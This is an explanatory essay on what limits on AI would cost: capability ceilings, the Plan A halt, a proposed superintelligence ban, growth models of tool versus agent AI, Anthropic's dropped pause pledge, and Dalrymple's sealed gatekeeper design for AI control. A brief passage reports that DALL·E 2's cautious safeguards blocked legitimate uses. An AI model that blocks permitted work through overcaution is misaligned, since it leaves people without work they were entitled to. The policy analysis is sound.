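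The case for newer models is strongest for long tasks. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that each AI model can complete, and this length has grown exponentially for years. Small improvements in accuracy can make a big difference on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. The first agent needs constant supervision while the second can do most of the job alone, though a user who asked each a single question would hardly notice the difference.

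Such jumps could explain why revenue has risen so much faster than consumer surplus. Consumers mostly ask short questions, which older models already answered reasonably well, while businesses have started paying for agents that finish whole jobs. If so, the typical chatbot user would lose little under a ceiling, while software companies would lose a lot.

Comparing AI output with consumer surplus also shows how little consumers' valuations depend on raw capability. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, and that quality-adjusted output was growing by about 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Better algorithms contributed most to this growth, ahead of more data centres and more efficient hardware (Marginal Revolution, *AI in gdp*, 2026). Consumer surplus rose by 48% in eight months, through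 a 17% rise in the number of users and a 27% rise in the average value per user. A ceiling on capability wouldn't stop more people from signing up. Better models can explain only some of the rise in value per user, since people also learn to get more from a tool as they use it.

These figures suggest steeply diminishing returns for ordinary users. They don't measure the value of discoveries, which may depend little on how many people ask for them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Carollo and colleagues cite another case, OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids.

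A ceiling set at the end of 2024 would have ruled out both proofs, and nobody could have known what they were missing. Neither proof has an obvious price, so the loss wouldn't have appeared in consumer surplus, revenue or GDP. The same problem affects a ceiling set today. Its supporters can point to everything people would keep, but most of what people would lose is unknown.

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave an even earlier example, arguing that people have warned about superintelligence for decades, and that if governments had stopped AI ten years ago, there would be no AlphaFold. Another reader replied that AlphaFold is a narrow system, which a halt to general AI needn't affect. The first doubted that regulators would have made the distinction, because AlphaFold uses the same kind of neural network. That is a fair objection to a crude ban on the technology, but it has less force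 against a ceiling that applies to general models and tests their abilities directly.

### Plan A, a halt with rapid growth

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the most detailed proposal so far for a temporary halt. *AI 2040* describes its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

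Kokotajlo gives four principles for the agreement:

- Governments prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI does the research that produces better AI.
- Developers publish how they train their models, though customers' use stays private.
- Companies in many countries reach similar abilities, so that no single one dominates.
- If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing capacity built since it began, so that a new race wouldn't start from a more dangerous point.

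The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes how it would be enforced in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Inspectors from both countries would trace existing chips, control the supply of new ones and monitor the data centres that house them. The group estimates that this would cover about 98.5% of AI chips. The two countries would then raise a shared ceiling in the early 2030s, and pause in the mid-2030s at AI that matches top human experts in every profession.

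Plan A would halt AI at a much higher level than today's, so its growth forecasts shouldn't be used as evidence about a ceiling in 2026. In those forecasts, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, after which governments limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone lives well on a dividend from the AI economy.

Once an AI can do everything an expert can, each new chip adds a worker, and each new robot adds one that can do physical jobs. If AI workers began as 1% of the workforce and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber people in seven years, and after that the economy would grow roughly as fast as their numbers. Capping AI at expert level would limit how clever each worker is, but not how many there are. Today's models can't yet do every part of most jobs, so extra copies would add much less.

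Alexander claims that this slow path would bring faster growth and earlier cures than most opponents of a slowdown expect from AI at full speed. That may be true, but he is comparing the AI Futures Project's forecast for the slow path with other people's forecasts for the fast one. The group itself forecasts that unrestricted AI would be superintelligent from 2030. Plan A could therefore be immensely valuable in the 2030s and still keep only a small share of the value that unrestricted AI could have produced in that decade.

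The group also considered Plan S, a shutdown in which people could keep using existing models but not create new ones. This is close to a ceiling at today's level. Alexander objects to going that slowly mainly because he thinks the agreement would probably collapse before anyone had used the time well, as arms-control treaties have. Secret projects would also have longer to catch up using hidden chips, and better hardware would eventually let small groups train dangerous models. He adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to threats that advanced AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

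Critics have attacked nearly every part of the plan, and *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of their arguments. Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped improve the plan, thinks AI will progress and spread through the economy more slowly than the plan assumes. Mowshowitz agrees that the growth figures are optimistic but thinks slower growth wouldn't change the recommendation much. Slower growth would still change what the pause is worth. If firms take decades to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the material abundance that makes the pause look like such a small sacrifice might not arrive before the pause ends.

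Another criticism is that the ceiling wouldn't hold. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that millions of AIs as good as top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, regardless of the rules. A defender of the plan replied that a secret project had only about a 10% chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040, but gave the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then. Others doubt that China would accept a deal that kept it behind the United States, or that the United States would agree to let China catch up.

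Kokotajlo's group is hardly more confident, giving Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo himself puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan happens. In Axios' *First look* (2026), he says it's still good to recommend the best course to an audience that probably won't listen.

The most basic disagreement is about whether superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz says that anyone who thinks it isn't should oppose Plan A, and several of Alexander's readers made the same point. On that view, a slowdown would delay useful inventions and prevent nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm, for example by concentrating control over AI. They see little need for a ceiling on capabilities, although their account of slow diffusion is one of the best reasons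 to think a ceiling would sacrifice little value in its first decade or so.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Plan A requires a treaty, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a domestic ban. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress hasn't passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

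*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) argues that the Act's precursor clause would make existing systems illegal. If that is right, the Act would give up much more value than a ceiling at today's level. A ceiling gives up only future models, but the Act would also take away some of the $172 billion a year that consumers already gain and the larger benefits that firms might get as they learn to use existing systems.

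Legislators have a reason to include precursors to superintelligence in a ban, because a law that applied only once someone had built a superintelligence might come too late. But the early signs of dangerous AI are often the same abilities that make current AI useful. For instance, a rule against any system that can help improve AI software would cover the coding agents that programmers already use. Legislators could exempt models already on sale and apply the rule only to more capable ones, but the ban would then cap AI capabilities at roughly today's level.

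In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This resembles the first principle of Plan A. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He has suggested requiring companies to spend, say, 80% of their computing power on serving customers and at most 20% on research and development, a rule that avoids having to define dangerous abilities. Developers could still build stronger models, but more slowly, and customers would have more computing power for existing AI.

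## What do growth models say is lost when AI is kept as a tool?

Economists can estimate what a limit on AI would cost by modelling a simplified economy as a set of equations, with and without the limit. The most direct attempt is *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI can only assist people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and businesses can run as many copies as their computers allow.

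Sytsma is looking for an upper bound on the economic benefit of agents, not a forecast, so Agent World has no AI accidents, political backlash or costly transition.

### How the RAND model works

The model starts from a standard equation for a country's output. In Tool World, output Y depends on physical capital K (such as machines and buildings), the number of human workers L and the level of technology A:

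Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%, and 1% more workers or 1% better technology (A) raises it by about 0.65%. AI doesn't appear in the equation and can raise output only by helping researchers improve A.

In Agent World, AI workers join the human ones:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Here N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace. Sytsma lets ω vary between 1 and 10. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person, so a value of 10 describes an agent that also works about twice as well or twice as fast.

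The number of agents depends on how much computing power the economy buys. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computers, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of the 2025 level. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help multiply themselves, which Sytsma represents by letting each computer run more agents as computing gets cheaper. More agents produce more output, which pays for more computers, which run more agents. Tool World has no such loop, and its workforce grows only as fast as the population, by 0.5–0.7% a year.

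A second equation describes research:

yearly change in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is the total research effort, and λ is a constant set so that technology improves by 0.9% in the first year. Sytsma starts φ at 0.45, based on evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. At that value, each time knowledge doubles, it takes about 46% more researchers to keep technology improving at the same rate.

AI tools make each human researcher 10–90% more productive. Agents count as additional researchers, each worth between 1 and 20 people. In Tool World, AI directly helps only human researchers, who start as 0.5% of the workforce.

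Many of these numbers are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations drawn from the ranges. The results were as follows:

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grew slightly faster, because agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

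The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can run, and Sytsma may underestimate this number. The study measures computing in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Based on the study's estimate of the brain's computing power, an agent as efficient as a brain would need about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day for a day's work, but Sytsma's range corresponds to 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days per agent. If agents are nearly as efficient as brains, banning them would sacrifice more value than Sytsma's model implies.

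### A few booms drive the average

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but this average overstates the typical gap. An economy that grows at the median rate of 4.6% for 20 years ends up only about 1.65 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%.

The rest comes from rare runs in which agents multiply explosively and make the economy hundreds or thousands of times larger. For example, if Agent World were 1.65 times as large as Tool World in 99 runs and 190 times as large in one, the average over all 100 would be about 3.5. The median is therefore a better estimate for someone who thinks such booms are physically or politically impossible.

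Sytsma also finds that using a few agents in research brings little benefit. Where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth is barely faster than in Tool World. Where they make up more than 90%, annual growth is over 30 percentage points higher than in Tool World by 2045. This is only weak evidence that a compromise, with some agents under close supervision, would keep little of the value, because agents are also cheap and capable in the runs where they make up most researchers. The runs don't test what would happen if agents were cheap but a law limited their number.

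### Do tools keep 1% of the value or 90%?

In 2045, tools raise output 3% above what it would have been without AI, and agents raise it 268%. Tools therefore keep about 1% of the output that AI could have added that year. Even measured against the median Agent World, they keep only about 4%. Still, 3% of American output in 2045 would be more than a trillion dollars a year.

Sytsma also adds up output over the whole 20 years, which makes the loss look much smaller. This requires two adjustments. One is discounting, which gives future output less weight than present output. At Sytsma's main rate of 8% a year, a dollar of output in 2045 counts as 21 cents.

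The other adjustment is for risk aversion. People are risk-averse if they prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Sytsma describes this with a utility function, a formula for how much a planner values an amount c:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log(c) when γ = 1

The higher γ is, the more the planner dislikes risk. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because the planner's attitude to a gamble stays the same if all the amounts in it double.

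The formula lets Sytsma replace a gamble with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount the planner would find equally good. An even chance of $100 or $400 is worth $250 on average, but its certainty equivalent is $225 when γ is 0.5, $200 when γ is 1 and only $108 when γ is 10. A very risk-averse planner cares almost entirely about the worst outcome, so the chance of an enormous boom hardly matters.

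Sytsma then calculates that, for the planner to like both worlds equally, Tool World's total discounted output would have to be 23% larger when γ is 0.5 and 10% larger when γ is 10. Tools therefore keep 81–91% of Agent World's total (1/1.23 to 1/1.10).

The two shares are so far apart because they measure different things. Most of the output in either world would exist without any AI, and the 81–91% share includes all of that output. The gap between the worlds also grows slowly, so most of it comes in later years, which discounting gives less weight. Risk aversion likewise gives less weight to the booms that dominate the 2045 average.

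The retained share over the 20 years should count only what AI adds, so neither number quite measures it. If the advantage from tools grows steadily to 3% in 2045, it raises total discounted output by about 1.2%. Combined with Sytsma's figures of 10% and 23%, this implies agents raise the total by about 11–24%. On this rough calculation, tools keep 5–11% of what AI could have added.

| What is compared | Share that tools keep |
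|---|---|
| Output added by AI, in 2045 | About 1% |
| All output, in 2045 | 28% |
| Output added by AI, over 20 years, discounted and adjusted for risk | About 5–11% |
| All output, over 20 years, discounted and adjusted for risk | 81–91% |

Total output is the right measure for judging whether a ban on agents would make society poor, and added output for judging how much of AI's potential the ban would waste.

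### What if tools help everyone?

The 1% figure depends heavily on the assumption that tools help only researchers. That assumption conflicts with the evidence from customer support and professional writing, where assistants that left people in charge saved a lot of time.

If tools also raised output throughout the economy by 15% by 2045, Tool World's output would be about 1.18 times the no-AI level (1.03 × 1.15). Tools would add 18% to output instead of 3%, and the retained share would rise from 1% to about 7%, above Dalrymple's interim target of 5%. Measured against the median Agent World, the share would be about a quarter.

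A 15% gain is towards the high end of published forecasts. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise annual American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for ten years, which compounds to a 16% gain. But that forecast wasn't limited to AI used as a tool, so some of the gain might require agents.

Tool World is also stricter than most proposals for limited AI. In Sytsma's equations, no AI may replace a worker, which rules out even the driverless taxis that Aguirre would allow. A model of Aguirre's proposal would need a third economy, in which narrow systems, but not general agents, replace some workers. Sytsma models only the two extremes, so the results can't show whether this third economy would be closer to Tool World or Agent World.

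### How much would safety have to be worth?

Sytsma's results can also be read as showing how much the safety benefits of avoiding agents must be worth for a planner to choose Tool World. Twenty years of Tool World's output, discounted at 8%, are worth about 12 times 2025 output. To accept Tool World, the planner with the lowest risk aversion needs an additional 23% of that value, or 2.8 times 2025 output. The most risk-averse planner needs an additional 10%, or 1.2 times 2025 output.

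Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, since preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more. The threshold is 1.2 times American output in 2025, or about $32 trillion by Sytsma's count. Spread over the period, that is like giving up a tenth of the country's output for two decades. Whether the danger justifies giving up that much depends on how likely it is, which is not part of the model.

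Stopping at 2045 understates the loss from banning AI agents, because the gap in output would still be growing. When Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue forever, the required benefit rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output. The formula gives a finite answer only if growth stays below the discount rate. If agents kept the economy growing at 10% a year while the planner discounted at 8%, the loss from banning them would be infinite.

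Delaying the date when agents can multiply themselves also loses value. Sytsma estimates that reaching it one year sooner is worth 60% of a year's output in the median run, or about 5% for each month. The uncertainty is large, with 5% of runs below 20% and another 5% above 380%. A lower discount rate of 5% raises the median to 70%, and a rate of 12% lowers it to 40%.

These figures probably overstate the cost of delay, because Sytsma's method moves the whole economy a year ahead, including growth that would have happened anyway. The same method would give roughly 20% of a year's output for an economy that grew by 2% a year with no agents. Subtracting that leaves about 40% of a year's output as the value of getting agents a year earlier.

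Sytsma also suggests that a 24-month delay would use up the most cautious planner's whole break-even amount, since 24 times 5% is 1.2 times output. This can't be right for a single planner, who would then lose as much from waiting two years for agents as from having none before 2045. Sytsma is combining a 5% figure from the median run with a break-even amount from a calculation that gives most weight to the worst runs.

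### Weak links

Agent World grows so quickly partly because AI agents can replace human workers in every task. Sytsma acknowledges that if agents and people depend on each other's work, the human workforce would still limit growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks this usually happens.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Personal computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer calculates almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the steps in production.

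Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this idea into a formula. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for too little of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a shortage of one holds back the rest. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would make the United States less than 1% richer, because software is about 2% of its GDP.

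They also consider all cognitive work that somebody could do remotely on a computer, which they assume to be a third of GDP. Infinite productivity at these tasks would raise total output by only about 19%, because the goods and services from the other two-thirds of the economy would still be scarce.

Weak links can greatly increase the share of value that tools keep. Suppose that tools double the productivity of cognitive work, while agents make it infinite. Extending Jones and Tonetti's formula to the tools gives these results:

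| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from tools | Gain from agents | Share that tools keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 19% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 238% | 10% |

With σ at 0.3, doubling productivity removes most of the bottleneck in cognitive work, and agents can add little more while bottlenecks remain elsewhere. With a higher σ, tasks substitute for one another more easily, and the extra cognitive work is worth much more. The share of AI's value that tools retain therefore depends at least as much on σ as on how good the tools are.

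The table leaves out the extra output that workers replaced by AI could produce in other jobs, which would increase the gain from agents. It also leaves out the physical work that agents might do by controlling robots. But even if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, the formula with σ at 0.3 gives an economy only about 3.6 times as large. That is roughly the average that Sytsma expects Agent World to reach by 2045, with agents that are far from infinitely productive.

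### Limits that last

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread over time. New ideas let machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which leads to more ideas. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth speeds up so slowly that incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. A limit that prevented all of this speed-up would make incomes in 2060 about 12% lower than they would be without the limit.

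In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, when incomes are 2.4 times the old trend. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. A newer version, in slides from May 2026 (Jones 2026), reaches 13% growth by 2040. Both versions start in 2020 with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the historical average, so the dates shouldn't be taken literally.

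The simulations differ mainly in how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number they call Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes, and if it is below 1, growth settles at

Φ × n / (1−Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. The fast simulation has a Φ of about 2. The slow one has a Φ of 0.95, which implies that growth will eventually settle at 19% a year, although getting there takes a very long time. With a Φ of 0.90, it would settle at 9%. So a permanent limit that slightly weakened the loop could halve growth in the distant future, and nobody would notice for decades.

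History also suggests that long-lasting limits greatly reduce growth when weak links hold back output. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more workers and capital can't explain. Improving machines at their existing tasks helps little once the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck.

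The 87% is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57%. A ban on general agents would be much milder than a freeze on all automation, since specialised machines could still take over new tasks.

A shorter freeze reduces productivity growth less. If the freeze had begun in 1987 instead, the software industry and retail trade would each have lost about half of their productivity growth, and the computer industry a fifth. Weak links are thus a reason to expect a limit to cause small losses if it is temporary and large ones if it is permanent.

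### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu expects so little from AI in the next decade that limits could hardly cost much. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the work that Americans do, weighted by wages.
2. It would be profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years.
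3. AI would cut labour costs there by 27%, the average from the studies of customer support and professional writing. Since labour is only part of the cost, the total saving is 14.4%.

Multiplying 20% by 23% by 14.4% gives an estimated 0.66% increase in total factor productivity over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowers this estimate to 0.53% because the studies looked at tasks that are easy to learn, and AI will probably save less on work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success. With the 0.66% estimate, GDP would rise by 0.93–1.56%, depending on how much businesses invest.

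If half of that GDP gain required agents, a ban on them would cost the United States about $160–270 billion a year by the end of the decade, roughly what chatbots are already worth to American consumers. The actual fraction is unknown because Acemoglu's data don't fully separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help people do.

Sytsma points out that Tool World's extra growth of 0.2 percentage points a year is close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.10–0.16. The agreement is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different effects. Acemoglu counts savings in ordinary work and leaves out any effect on science, because he thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely within ten years. In Tool World, AI improves only science. If both estimates were right, they could be added.

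Acemoglu's method gives very different answers with different inputs. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of the empirical choices and got an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The inputs are also old. The 27% saving comes from early chatbots, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. If AI became profitable for 80% of the affected work and the saving doubled, the gain would be about 4.6% instead of 0.66%.

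Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still expects a productivity gain of about 0.55% over ten years. Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that for really large gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. If he is wrong, his reasoning implies that a limit on general agents would rule out the systems that could produce large gains. Once AGI is within reach, his estimate would no longer support the claim that limits sacrifice little value.

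### Why the forecasts disagree

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint and AI researchers mostly don't. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor describes a talk by Jones as largely sensible but still expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, believing that machines will take over human tasks sooner than Jones assumes.

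Expert surveys put the loss from limits between Acemoglu's estimate and Sytsma's. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to imagine rapid progress, with AI as competent as a top chief executive and robots that can run a factory alone by 2030. They expected growth of 3.5% a year in that case, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. By 2050, the American economy would be 25% larger with rapid progress. AI experts expected more, with growth reaching 5.3% by 2050, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

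Holding AI to the economists' overall forecast would therefore reduce output in 2050 by about a fifth, compared with a 72% loss by 2045 in Sytsma's average Tool World. However, the overall forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress, so the survey doesn't test tools against agents.

All of these estimates measure output, which can differ a lot from what people gain. Acemoglu gives a speculative example in which AI raises GDP by 2% but leaves people 0.72% worse off, because some of the new output is things like manipulative advertising and defences against AI-powered hacking. Sytsma's planner also values everything Agent World produces, including the share spent on more computers, which can reach a tenth of output and which nobody enjoys directly.

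Output can also understate the loss. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) suggests that better health may matter more than growth if research with AI gives people alive today several more decades of healthy life. GDP would include what patients paid for the treatments, but not what the extra years were worth to them. The loss from a ban could be far larger than any of these models shows if finding such treatments required agents, but patients might lose very little if good tools were enough.

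## Will competitors accept limits that cost them value?

Each developer decides for itself whether to limit its AI, although growth models treat a limit as a single choice for the whole economy. A developer that limits its AI bears the whole loss of value, while everyone, including its rivals, shares the safety benefit. If the danger from AI is proportional to how much people use it, a developer with a fifth of the market can remove at most a fifth of the danger by limiting its systems, and less if its customers move to a rival without limits. Every developer might therefore refuse a limit that would leave them all better off if they adopted it together.

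Leike claims that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because, as he points out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, companies that build products on a language model can switch suppliers very easily. A small handicap could therefore lose a developer many customers in the long run. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free to download.

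There is also evidence that a company can spend on safety and still compete. *Have we already lost?*, an essay from April 2026, says people widely consider Anthropic's best models a match for OpenAI's, although Anthropic has less computing power. But Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers add only about 1% to its computing costs, so its success doesn't show that a developer could survive a 10% increase, let alone a limit on its models' capabilities.

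### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to give up much more value. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

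The promise had always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would have triggered very expensive measures or a pause.

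Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguard if the cost was similar. It turned protection against theft of its models by the most capable governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. So the company still accepts the burdens it can bear alone, but has made the larger ones depend on what others do.

Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, even though a company that wants to keep selling AI has an obvious interest in believing that a pause would make the world less safe. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, and they argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. The reversal also gives rivals who might agree to limits together less reason to believe one another's promises.

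### What a gatekeeper would allow

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA contains the most detailed attempt to calculate when rivals would accept a limit. Under his proposal, developers could build very powerful AI but would keep it in a sealed computer system. Instead of dealing with the public, it would design narrower systems that people could check. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. Experts, with help from weaker AI, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and define what counts as harm. Other people audit their work.
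2. The powerful AI designs a system for one job, such as deciding when a power grid's batteries should charge. It also produces a proof that the probability of harm stays below a set level, for example one in 10,000, under every condition the model allows.
3. A simple program checks the proof, and the new system leaves the sealed computer only if the proof is correct.
4. Once the system is running, a gatekeeper checks each action in advance. If an action might lead to a situation from which the system couldn't recover, a simple backup controller takes over.

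The proof covers only the harms people thought to define, and it is only as accurate as their model of the world. But checking a definition of harm is much easier than checking every decision of a system smarter than its inspectors.

Unlike many forms of Tool AI, this design permits autonomous systems, but it gives up generality. In January 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple said that the design couldn't produce a remote worker able to step into any office job. He spoke of it covering perhaps 15% of the economy. By 2026 he estimated that 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks people could specify precisely enough. Neither figure measures the share of AI's value that the design would keep, because AI might add far more value to some kinds of work than to others.

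### A game between two developers

According to Dalrymple, rivals could agree to this restriction if it met his interim target, which is to keep more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value and last less than 15 years. He means that the agreement would be a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone.

The claim comes from a game with two players. Each chooses either to limit its AI or to race ahead without limits, and one of them wins. Dalrymple makes these assumptions:

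- If the winner is racing, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophic accident. If the winner uses limited AI, the chance is 0.6%. An accident leaves both players with 0.
- Winning with unrestricted AI and avoiding an accident is worth 1. Losing to such a winner is worth 0.1.
- Two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A player who accepts limits alone has only a 5% chance.
- Winning with limited AI is worth α, a number between 0 and 1. The loser gets at least 99% as much, because Dalrymple expects the developers of limited AI to share its benefits.

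The value of α depends on how long the limit lasts and on how much value AI keeps during that time:

α = α₀ × (1 − γ^T) + γ^T

Here T is the number of years the limit lasts, α₀ is the share of value retained during those years, and γ discounts each year's value by the US interest rate at the time, 5.33%. After T years the limit ends and the players get the full value of unrestricted AI. So α is the share retained over the whole future, with later years counting for less.

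In Dalrymple's own case of a successful programme, the limit lasts ten years and AI keeps 16.9% of its value during that time. The first ten years contain about 40.5% of all discounted value, and the later years contain the other 59.5%. This gives an α of about 66% (16.9% × 40.5% + 59.5%).

A player who races against a limited rival wins 95% of the time and then avoids an accident half the time, which is worth 0.475. The rival's small chance of winning and sharing adds about 0.03, for a total of 0.51. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

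| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival limits | Your payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

You do better by matching your rival, whether it accepts limits (0.66 for accepting them too, against 0.51 for racing) or races (0.28 for racing too, against 0.08 for accepting limits). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Cooperation and a race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what the players expect of each other.

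With a lower α, the game changes. Limiting together is worth about 0.989α to each player, breaking away from a limited rival is worth 0.475 + 0.049α, and a race is worth 0.275. Comparing these gives the boundaries:

| α | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50.5% | Stag hunt | Each player accepts limits if it expects the other to |
| 27.8% to 50.5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Both would gain from shared limits, but each does better by racing |
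| Below 27.8% | Deadlock | Both prefer a race to shared limits |

A later text description of Dalrymple's diagram gives different conditions. It places the stag hunt at 14 years or less and at least 50% of the value, which would exclude both of the points that it says are stag hunts. The mistake comes from reading the ends of curved boundaries as the sides of boxes. A short limit needs to retain very little value, and only a limit that lasts almost forever needs to retain half. (The description also rounds the 16.9% in Dalrymple's calculation to 20%.)

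### How much does the 5% matter?

Dalrymple's formula gives results slightly different from his headline claim. With a retained share of 5%, the agreement is stable for up to 14.2 years. Extending that limit to 15 years would require a retained share of 8.6%.

Keeping 5% of the value has little effect on how long the agreement stays stable. An agreement to halt completely, which would keep none of the value, would be stable for 13.1 years, and keeping 5% adds only one year. Even the share of about 1% that RAND's model implies for tools in 2045 would be enough for a 13-year limit. The result depends almost entirely on the promise that the limit will end and the players will then get all of AI's value, so it does not support a permanent limit that keeps 5%.

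The players also need to trust each other. In the ten-year case, accepting limits is the better bet only if a player thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. Dalrymple's diagram also marks how people might see the prospects after a successful programme, with a limit of 13 years and a retained share of 6%. At that point the required confidence rises to about 87%, and it approaches 100% near the 14.2-year boundary. More value along the way therefore helps mainly by allowing the agreement to hold with less trust.

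Real agreements would involve more than two players, which makes it harder to trust that everyone will comply. If a developer has five rivals and each is 90% likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that they all comply is 59%.

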